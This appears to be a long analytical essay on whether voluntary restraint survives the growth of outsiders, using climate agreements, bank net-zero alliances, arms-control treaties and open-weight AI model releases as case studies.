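The more familiar channel is trade. A limit on emissions makes steel or cement more expensive to produce at home, so customers buy more from countries without a limit, and over time new plants open there. The other channel is fuel prices. When countries with a limit burn less oil and coal, the world price falls and other countries burn more, even if no factory moves.

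Suppose adopters cut their emissions by 100 tonnes, but trade shifts 5 tonnes abroad and cheaper fuel adds another 10 there. Leakage is then 15%, and global emissions fall by 85 tonnes.

Economists have often forecast leakage of 5% to 20% from policies like Kyoto. These forecasts come from models of the world economy and depend heavily on assumptions such as how readily buyers switch to foreign goods and how far fuel producers cut output when prices fall.

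In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) instead used trade records to calculate the carbon dioxide emitted abroad in making each country's imports. Binding Kyoto commitments raised the carbon embodied in imports from countries without commitments by about 8%, and made imports about 3% more carbon-intensive. An earlier version covered 38 countries and 12 sectors from 1995 to 2005.

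The 8% is a percentage of the emissions embodied in imports, whereas a leakage rate is a percentage of the cut in emissions at home. If a country imported goods embodying 200 tonnes of emissions from countries without targets, an 8% rise would add 16 tonnes. That would cancel 40% of a 40-tonne cut at home but only 10% of a 160-tonne cut.

Related work suggests that the offset was large. Felbermayr (2018) reports that Kyoto reduced the emissions produced inside member countries but had no effect on their carbon footprints, which count the emissions from everything a country consumes, wherever the goods were made. Because countries chose whether to ratify Kyoto, simply comparing members with non-members would be misleading. Felbermayr therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict ratification. Joining the court reflects a government's willingness to join treaties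 and has no obvious connection with its steel industry.

The dates are a reason for caution. The analysis compared 1995–2000 with 2004–2007, but the Kyoto limits did not apply until 2008, so it measured what countries did in anticipation of them. China also joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, between the two periods. Comparing importers with and without targets should remove most of the effect of China's entry, but some would remain if Europe's trade with China happened to grow faster than other countries' did.

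Research on the EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005, has mostly found little or no leakage from European manufacturing. Power stations and factories must hold a permit for each tonne they emit, but the EU gives many permits free to industries it thinks might otherwise move abroad. If a permit costs €50, a steelworks that emits 100,000 tonnes would pay €5 million if it had to buy every permit, but only €500,000 if it got 90% of them free. It would still gain €50 for each tonne it avoided, because it could sell the spare permit or buy one fewer. It would also have a reason to stay if closing meant losing the free permits.

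Permits were also cheap for much of the market's first fifteen years. The European results therefore show that a limit causes little leakage when it is mild or when firms are well shielded from its cost. They are weaker evidence about a strict limit without that protection.

The two kinds of research also measure different things. Studies of manufacturing try to detect production that has moved, so they miss most of the fuel-price channel, which the economic models include. Finding no leakage from factories is therefore compatible with a forecast of 10% leakage overall. Neither free permits nor charges on the carbon in imports reduce leakage through fuel prices.

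### Pledges from everyone

By the time governments negotiated the Paris Agreement in 2015, a treaty that limited only rich countries' emissions could no longer do much about the total. Paris asked every country for a pledge and let each one choose its own. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, sets out how the two designs differ:

| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a target | Industrialised countries | All members |
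| Who sets it | Governments offer targets, then negotiate them together | Each government for itself |
| What is binding | Meeting the target | Submitting a pledge every five years |
| How a target changes | By formal amendment of the treaty | The government uploads a new pledge to a registry |
| Penalty for missing it | Loss of benefits such as carbon trading | None |

Under the Paris Agreement, each pledge is supposed to go further than the last, but nobody can enforce this. The agreement thus weakened the commitment in order to convert a large number of non-adopters.

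It also changed how restraint can fail. Because nearly every country is a member, few countries remain outside to outgrow the members. Restraint can still fail if the pledges are too weak or governments don't meet them.

World emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes, according to the UN Environment Programme's annual assessment, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces in part. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Most of that increase came from countries that are parties to the Paris Agreement.

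About two thirds of countries have submitted new pledges. If they keep all their pledges, emissions in 2035 will be 11–15% below the 2025 level. A reasonable chance of staying below 2°C of warming requires a 24% cut, and returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century requires 45%.

The pledges also require little beyond what governments are already doing. Borenstein's *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reports that the UN team expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 on current policies and 2.6°C if every country does what it has promised. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, puts these figures at 2.7°C and 2.6°C. Meeting the pledges would therefore be poor evidence of restraint. Governments' long-term promises would lower projected warming to about 1.9°C if they kept them all, but most fall due decades from now.

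Emissions have been growing more slowly, by 0.8% a year over the past decade compared with 1.7% between 1990 and 2016. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4% this year, partly because of the Iran conflict and partly because of cheap solar and wind power, neither of which is a form of restraint.

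The United States left the Paris Agreement under President Trump's first administration, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026 (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program). It has also given notice that it will leave the underlying climate convention, effective February 2027 (United Nations, 2026). These moves followed changes of president, with no sudden change in foreign competition.

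Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06–0.07°C to the warming expected by 2100. The estimate assumes that the United States would have met them. American greenhouse gas emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, by far the largest increase of any country, but the Global Carbon Project expects the country's fossil carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 1.3% in 2026, close to the EU's 1.5%, as coal use falls after a spike.

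The larger danger is that others will follow. Johan Rockström, a climate scientist whom Borenstein quotes, expects other countries to ease off if the biggest historical emitter does little. There is some sign of this in Climate Action Tracker's list of governments that are rolling back climate policy, which includes Canada and New Zealand along with the United States. Both remain in the agreement, but a government that keeps its pledge while dropping its climate policies is less likely to meet that pledge. The warming implied by all countries' 2030 and 2035 targets has stayed at 2.6°C, so countries have not generally retreated from their pledges so far.

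### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Companies made climate pledges too, and one of the largest groups to do so collapsed in less than a year. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 with UN backing. Its members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, meaning they would finance no more emissions than other activities removed. At its peak, the alliance had nearly 150 members with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

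The departures began in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election. American banks left first and Canadian banks followed (ESG Dive, 2025). In April 2025 the alliance tried to keep the rest by loosening its rules. It gave banks more flexibility in setting climate targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025), and no longer required them all to aim for 1.5°C. More banks left anyway. In August the alliance suspended its work and asked members to vote on turning it into a source of guidance with no members. Members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October.

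The alliance shrank because members left, not because faster-growing banks outside it diluted its share. To keep the remaining members, the alliance weakened its commitment, but more left. For slower growth alone to cut a group's share of banking assets from 40% to 30% in one year, its members would have to grow 44 percentage points slower than other banks, which is out of the question for large banks.

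The banks' departures seem to have had more to do with American politics, which changed in late 2024, than with competition. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. Fear of lawsuits was already driving banks out before Trump took office, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure* (2025). A bank that refuses to lend to an oil company does lose the interest and fees to a bank that agrees, but that was equally true in 2022, when banks were still joining, and it was true in Singapore as well as New York.

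In March 2025, months after the big American banks had left the alliance, five of the six still had their own climate targets, and only Wells Fargo had dropped them, according to the Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. Singapore's three large banks kept their plans after the alliance closed. Most of these banks gave up their membership, which was what exposed them to lawsuits, but kept their targets. They should have dropped the targets too if the limits on lending had been costing them too much business.

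A less flattering explanation is that the targets cost the banks little because they changed little. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that campaigns against fossil fuel lending, judged them too weak to meet global climate goals and found that banks had continued to finance new fossil fuel projects. Economists who independently examined loan records from 19 European countries found that banks with net-zero commitments did not cut lending to polluting industries any more than other banks did. This evidence suggests that the alliance is a poor test of whether competition destroys restraint, because its members showed little restraint to begin with.

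Companies that try to solve a collective action problem by agreement may face antitrust action. If banks all agree to stop lending to coal mines, for example, regulators may accuse them of running a cartel, a risk that governments do not face when they sign a treaty.

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a sister group of investment firms, survived by requiring less of its members. It suspended its work in January 2025, after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. In October it dropped the requirement that members commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

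### Losing share and leaving

Sorting these cases by type of failure makes it possible to ask whether the adopters that lost share were the ones that gave up.

| Case | Type of failure |
|---|---|
| EU and others with targets in both Kyoto periods | Dilution |
| Canada, 2011 | Exit |
| Japan and Russia, after 2012 | Exit in effect, since they stayed members but accepted no new targets |
| New Zealand, after 2012 | Weakening, from a binding target to a non-binding one |
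| United States under Paris | Exit, twice |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Exit by American and Canadian banks, then weakening, then more exits |
| Net Zero Asset Managers initiative | Exit by BlackRock, then weakening |

The United States does not appear under Kyoto because it never adopted the limit.

The cost of meeting a Kyoto target is a better guide to which countries left the protocol than their loss of share in world emissions. The EU's share shrank for thirty years, yet it beat its second Kyoto target, with 2020 emissions 31% below their 1990 level against a promised 20%. Canada left after its emissions had risen by about a quarter, when it was failing to meet its target and would have had to pay for credits if it stayed.

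Growth outside the treaty still mattered as an argument. American and Canadian politicians both objected that China had no limit, and each year of Chinese growth strengthened that objection, whatever was happening to their own countries' share. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment behaved similarly, responding more to what a rival had just done than to how far behind they were.

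## Arms control when outsiders build and members leave

Arms control is a harsher test of restraint than climate policy because a country that disarms alone may lose a war, which is worse than the loss of industry it may suffer by cutting emissions alone. If the growth of non-adopters usually destroys restraint, the effect should be clearest in arms treaties.

### China and the INF Treaty

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. China never joined. In 2017 Harry Harris, the admiral who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles and that the treaty would have banned about 95% of them.

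The United States stayed in the treaty while China built roughly 1,900 missiles of a kind that members could not own. The treaty allowed similar missiles on ships and aircraft, so the United States could respond to China without leaving.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing the 9M729, a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty. By early 2019 Russia had deployed about 100 of them, according to American officials, and that August the United States left the treaty. It had stayed in for thirty years while China, which never joined, built up about 1,900 missiles, but it left within a few years of the Russian deployment. This suggests that Russia's breach mattered more than China's growth.

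However, China's missiles did make the treaty less worth saving. John Bolton, who was national security adviser when the United States announced its exit, had argued in 2011 that the country should leave unless others such as China joined. President Trump also mentioned China when he announced the decision. The American military tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days after the treaty ended, which suggests that some officials already wanted one. Most likely, Russia's breach gave the United States a reason for leaving that its allies could accept, while China's missiles discouraged it from trying harder to repair the treaty.

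Outsiders may also have influenced Russia. In 2007 President Putin complained that countries such as India, Iran and Pakistan had missiles that the treaty banned only for Russia and the United States. Those countries are closer to Russia than to the United States. Later that year the two governments invited other states to join the ban, but none did. If Russia cheated because of this grievance, outsiders helped to bring the treaty down.

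Both former members now field such missiles. Russia has used its new Oreshnik missile with conventional warheads against Ukraine and has deployed the missile to Belarus (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*). The United States returned ground-launched missiles to Japan in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

### The expiry of New START

Opponents of renewing New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also pointed to China. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but seems to have kept roughly to the limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the American government thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024 but was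 highly confident that there had been no large-scale violation.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward", RFE/RL reported.

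China still has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. Kristensen and Korda put its stockpile at about 620 in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier, and their figures imply about 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia. Adding 20 warheads a year, China would need more than 150 years to match the current American stockpile, and even at 100 a year it would need about thirty. China may have deployed at most 34 warheads, while New START allowed each member 1,550.

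But China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States or Russia. A planner who wants to be able to destroy enemy missiles before launch has to count every new silo as a target, whether or not it holds a warhead. By that measure, China had grown a great deal. Whether dilution helped to end New START therefore depends on what American nuclear forces are for, and American officials disagree about that. In August 2026 the Pentagon previewed a review that will recommend more short-range, lower-yield weapons, and NBC News reported that the review would put less weight on destroying enemy forces first. If so, China's silos become a weaker reason for a larger long-range arsenal.

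Neither government has bound itself again since February. Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, denied knowing of any gentlemen's agreement to keep to the limits, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported within days of the expiry that the US Navy had begun loading more missiles onto some submarines. Liang's later *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) is more cautious. It reports that Congress has funded the reopening of submarine missile tubes and ordered plans for adding warheads to land-based missiles, but that officials have not said whether the deployed force will grow. The navy had disabled four tubes on each of fourteen submarines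 to comply with the treaty, so reopening them all would make room for 56 more missiles.

Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, estimates that the two countries could each deploy hundreds of extra warheads within weeks and that their deployed forces could double within a few years. This gives both a reason to hold back, since neither wants to start a race the other can join so quickly. It also makes the present restraint fragile, because they no longer exchange the data that would show whether it continues.

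Diplomacy has produced little so far. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday". According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set out no steps towards limits. That morning Trump had told an interviewer that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which is more than half of its stockpile. If Trump described the offer correctly, China can be persuaded to stop building, but this would require a US cut that he called "a hard thing".

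### A naval treaty that fixed everyone's share

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 dealt with dilution by fixing each member's share of battleship tonnage. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of about 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. As long as everyone obeyed, no member could outgrow another in battleships. Navies spent their money on cruisers instead, because the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited total cruiser tonnage for the three largest navies. It allowed Japan about 70% of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but only 60% in heavy cruisers.

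Fixed shares removed one problem but created another, because many Japanese naval officers regarded anything below 70% of American strength as both dangerous and insulting. Politicians who defended the treaties risked their lives, and in 1932 a group of young naval officers murdered the prime minister. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

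Japan left because its politics and its ambitions in China had changed. No other navy, inside or outside the agreement, had grown faster than Japan's. The United States had built so few ships in the 1920s that it was well below its quota, so Japan's actual share of naval strength was larger than the share it was allowed.

Japan had misjudged which navy the treaty was holding back. The American economy was about six times the size of Japan's, so an unlimited race favoured the United States. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, when the treaty limit had been 35,000. In 1940 Congress authorised a 70% expansion of the American fleet. By late 1941 Japan's navy was about 70% the size of the American one, the ratio its officers had wanted, but its planners expected that to fall to about 30% by 1944. A member that resents its share can therefore destroy a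 treaty even when the treaty protects that share.

The United States, Britain and France tried to carry on without Japan. Their new treaty of 1936 had a clause that let members exceed the limits if an outsider did. In 1938 they used it to raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 tons to 45,000. The clause meant they didn't have to either obey a limit that Japan ignored or abandon the treaty, but it also made their limits depend on what Japan built.

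### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without asking for anything in return, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then greatly expanded its programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

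In theory, this was the worst situation for an adopter. Its main rival had promised the same restraint but was breaking that promise on an enormous scale and without competition. The convention had no inspectors who might have discovered the violation.

American restraint held anyway, and ignorance of the Soviet programme was only part of the reason. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention the next year, but did not restart its own programme. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the scale of the Soviet programme. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, and the United States still did not restart its own. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, so the 1980s are the better test of American restraint.

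The United States kept to its renunciation mostly because it had given up little of value. Its generals thought germs slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Nixon's advisers also feared that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A large Soviet programme did not weaken any of these reasons. Darwin's argument assumes that restraint is a disadvantage, but here that premise failed, so the growth of the Soviet programme gave the United States little reason to follow.

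The restraint did not protect anyone from Soviet weapons, though. This was a weakest-link problem, so American restraint would not have helped if a war or a larger accident had released smallpox.

### Landmines and Russia's neighbours

In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Members may not use, make, store or transfer them. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which have most of the world's largest armies, stayed out from the start.

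The ban on antipersonnel mines seems to have influenced some countries that never joined it. More than fifty countries once made these mines, but by the early 2020s only about a dozen still did or reserved the right to. Several of those that had stopped, including Egypt and Israel, were not members. Governments also almost stopped trading the mines openly, and Russia, China, India and Pakistan all announced full or partial limits on exports. As more countries banned the mines, exporters had fewer customers and faced more embarrassment for selling them.

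Some of this change came before the treaty. The United States banned mine exports in 1992, so the same campaign against landmines probably produced both its policy and the treaty. The influence was not permanent either, since the United States decided in November 2024 to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

Five members close to Russia then left. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, though the five were only 3% of the Mine Ban Treaty's 166 members. Ukraine cannot leave while it is at war, but says it has suspended the treaty. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension.

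All five gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Russia had been outside the treaty with millions of mines for the treaty's whole history, including when each of the five decided to join, and its stock had not suddenly grown. The five had changed their estimate of how likely they were to need mines themselves.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports new use, production and acquisition of landmines. It also reports that landmines and other explosives left behind by wars killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals cannot have caused that increase, because the first took effect in the last days of the year. If they do harm civilians, the evidence will come later, and some of it may come from countries that follow the five in leaving.

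### Why there are only nine nuclear states

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

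Under the treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, all other members agree to give up nuclear weapons permanently and accept inspection of their nuclear material. Almost every country has joined. Kennedy may have overestimated how many governments wanted a bomb, so we can't measure the treaty's effect by the gap between his forecast and the outcome. But several countries that could have built a bomb, including Japan, West Germany and Sweden, did not.

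Security guarantees are a convincing explanation for nuclear restraint among America's allies. A state under another's protection has less need for its own weapons and more to lose if it angers its protector. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops, and gave it up when the Americans threatened to reduce their support further. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2014) found that guarantees made states less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Yet Britain and France built nuclear weapons while allied to the United States, and Sweden abandoned its programme without any formal guarantee.

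Inspections have a mixed record. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme at other sites, some of them nearby. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. Inspections make cheating slower and riskier, and they reassure neighbours who might otherwise build a bomb out of fear, but they cannot stop a government that is willing to leave the treaty.

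Controls on suppliers mainly delay weapons programmes. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and exporting countries responded by agreeing on common rules for nuclear sales. Pakistan still obtained centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and a network run by one of its scientists, A. Q. Khan, later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya gave up its programme before it had made a weapon, so the delay was useful in that case.

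None of this shows that the treaty itself matters, since a government that does not want a bomb loses nothing by signing. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) used countries' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make international commitments. After accounting for that willingness, they still found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were considerably less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons.

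This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but it is not conclusive. A country that has joined many other treaties, as India has, might still have a particular reason to want a bomb, such as a hostile neighbour. If states refused this treaty because they already planned to build weapons, an estimate of their general willingness to join treaties would not account for that. The finding weakens the argument that states would have behaved the same way without the treaty, but some of the apparent effect may still be selection.

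The treaty is under strain. Its five-yearly review conference collapsed on the last day in 2026 because the United States and Iran could not agree. The United States also accuses China of testing a nuclear device in 2020, which China denies, and American officials have argued that the norm against testing is an illusion. But the treaty has survived for decades while its recognised nuclear powers kept improving their arsenals and four countries outside it acquired or enlarged theirs. The growth of those four arsenals did not set off the general rush for nuclear weapons that Kennedy feared.

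### Why arms control is rare

Rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though arms races waste money and limits could often leave both sides safer and richer. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the difficulty of inspection. A state will not disarm unless it can check that its rival has done the same, but a rival that opens its bases to inspectors may also show its enemy what to attack and how. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to prove compliance without endangering the inspected state.

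This can rule out a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement saves each state 10 units compared with an arms race. A state that cheats gains 30 if inspectors miss it and nothing if they catch it. If inspectors catch cheats with probability *m*, cheating is worth 30(1 − *m*) on average, so complying is at least as good as cheating only when *m* is at least two thirds.

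Suppose that inspection also makes a state easier to attack, which reduces its gain by 12*m* whether or not it cheats. An honest state then gets 10 − 12*m* from the agreement, which is worthwhile only if *m* is below about 83%. A deal is therefore possible if inspectors catch between 67% and 83% of cheats. If exposure instead reduces the gain by 18*m*, the upper limit falls to 56%, below the 67% minimum, so no level of inspection works. The talks then fail even though both states prefer mutual disarmament to an arms race, and even if neither is greedy or dishonest.

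Coe and Vaynman test the idea on the great powers between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq after 1991. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons but obstructed inspectors, partly because it feared they were helping the United States find targets. The fear was reasonable, since American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq.

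More recently, in June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that international inspectors had been visiting, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Foreign intelligence services already knew about the sites, so inspection may have added little to the danger. But the bombing may make other governments more reluctant to admit inspectors.

The same trade-off helps to explain which weapons states have managed to limit.

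| Limit | What would prove compliance | What checking could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Counting ships, which are hard to hide | Very little |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Finding none, since one is a violation | Some bases and factories |
| Long-range nuclear weapons | Counting launchers by satellite and warheads on a sample of missiles | Some missile details, but not where submarines are |
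| Biological weapons | Searching laboratories and vaccine factories | Commercial secrets and defences against disease |
| Nuclear weapons in states without them | Accounting for nuclear material | Little, unless the state fears an attack on its nuclear sites |

Biological weapons are the hardest case in the table, and the only one in which states agreed to a ban without inspections. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would put defence and business secrets at risk. Even in the easy cases, outsiders can miss important details. Foreign navies knew in the late 1930s that Japan was building large battleships, but not how large.

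AI developers face a milder version of the problem, because the outside evaluators that Amodei wants companies to admit would see research that rivals want.

Coe and Vaynman's account also implies that when states refuse to limit a weapon, they may be willing to stop growing their arsenals but have no safe way to prove that they have stopped. Their refusal therefore does not show that they fear being outgrown. A slower rival would not solve the problem of proof, but a way of checking that reveals less might.

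### States sign what they can afford

Like the Kyoto Protocol, all these treaties look more effective than they are, because the states that join are mostly those that give up little by doing so. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never had a serious nuclear weapons programme, and most members of the landmine treaty have no hostile army on their border.

States for which restraint became riskier after they joined are a better test. Finland and Norway both border Russia and both belonged to the landmine treaty when Russia invaded Ukraine, but only Finland left. However, Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long and Norway's is about 200. Finland had also waited until 2012 to join because its army wanted to keep its mines, whereas Norway had hosted the negotiations that produced the treaty. So even in this comparison, the state that left was the one that had found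 the limit harder to accept.

Japan and South Korea had both renounced nuclear weapons long before North Korea, their hostile neighbour, first tested one in 2006. Both have the industry to build their own. In the twenty years since that test, North Korea's and China's arsenals have grown, but neither Japan nor South Korea has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both have had American protection throughout, so we cannot know how long their restraint would have lasted without it.

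## Open-weight models outside the safety commitments

A developer that publishes an AI model's weights, its trained parameters, cannot get them back if it later regrets the decision. Anyone who has downloaded them can copy them at almost no cost and run the model privately. Governments, by contrast, can destroy missiles they regret building, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with 2,692 of theirs.

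A company that sells access to a closed model can ban abusive customers, strengthen weak safeguards or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but the developer cannot see who is breaking it, and users can remove the model's built-in safeguards.

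Open weights are a harder test of restraint than a rival's sales. If a careless rival goes bankrupt or accepts safety limits, its closed models can disappear from the market, but its open models stay in circulation. A developer that accepts limits can apply them only to the open models it has yet to release.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it initially released only a version about a twelfth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

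By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Allen Institute for AI adopted staged release for their own work. But on 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two Brown University researchers, published a model as large as the one OpenAI was withholding. Training it took about $50,000 worth of computing.

Restraint had spread by imitation, but one exception defeated it about six months after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI and its academic partners used the time to study the risks. People found text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from the next largest version, and OpenAI's detection software recognised about 95% of what the full model wrote. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so nobody learned whether a six-month delay would help against a dangerous model.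 But the episode did show that a capability stays private only until any group able to reproduce it decides to publish.

### How far behind open models are

Training a leading model now costs far more than $50,000, so fewer groups can copy one, but the groups that can do so still take only months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single score. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

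*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer figures based on a different index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had a lag of 177 days.

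The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found longer lags. In April, it estimated that V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which another Chinese company released in June, was about as capable as one OpenAI had released six months earlier. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, plausibly because developers tune the models more heavily for public tests.

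Restraint by closed developers also distorts these figures. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and holds it back until April, and an open model matches it in July. The published lag, counted from release, is three months, but the company's real lead was six. If closed developers start holding models back for longer, open ones will seem to catch up even if nobody's rate of progress has changed.

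AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind on hacking, where the danger is most immediate. The open models it tested through most of 2025 were six to ten months behind. In October 2026, Barry found a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

A model can be close to the frontier in general ability and well behind it in hacking. In May 2026 Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came third on a leading index of general ability. The British and American institutes then tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it averaged 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack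 on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, but the best models did so in 20. Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it could probably attack a small, badly defended company without human help once someone had given it initial access to the network.

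Since 2023 the general lag of open models behind closed ones has stayed within a few months, so the two have been improving at about the same pace. This measure shows little sign of the growth gap that Darwin's argument depends on.

### Downloads, use and revenue

Chinese open models have overtaken American ones in downloads, one measure of how widely models are used, but estimates of the lead vary. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American developers for 15.8%. Most of the other downloads were of models published by individuals and online communities, many of which repackage companies' models.

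The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* attributes much higher figures to the same study, 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. The difference probably comes from how downloads are counted. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day. The Decoder's figures imply about 6 billion downloads, nearly three times as many as the study analysed, so they probably include repeated downloads by automated software. Hugging Face (2026) puts China's share over the past year at 41%.

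*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked only about 1,500 prominent language models. Between March 2025 and March 2026, total downloads of the Chinese models rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion, while those of the American models rose from 177 million to 723 million. At these rates, the ratio of American to Chinese total downloads halves about every eight months.

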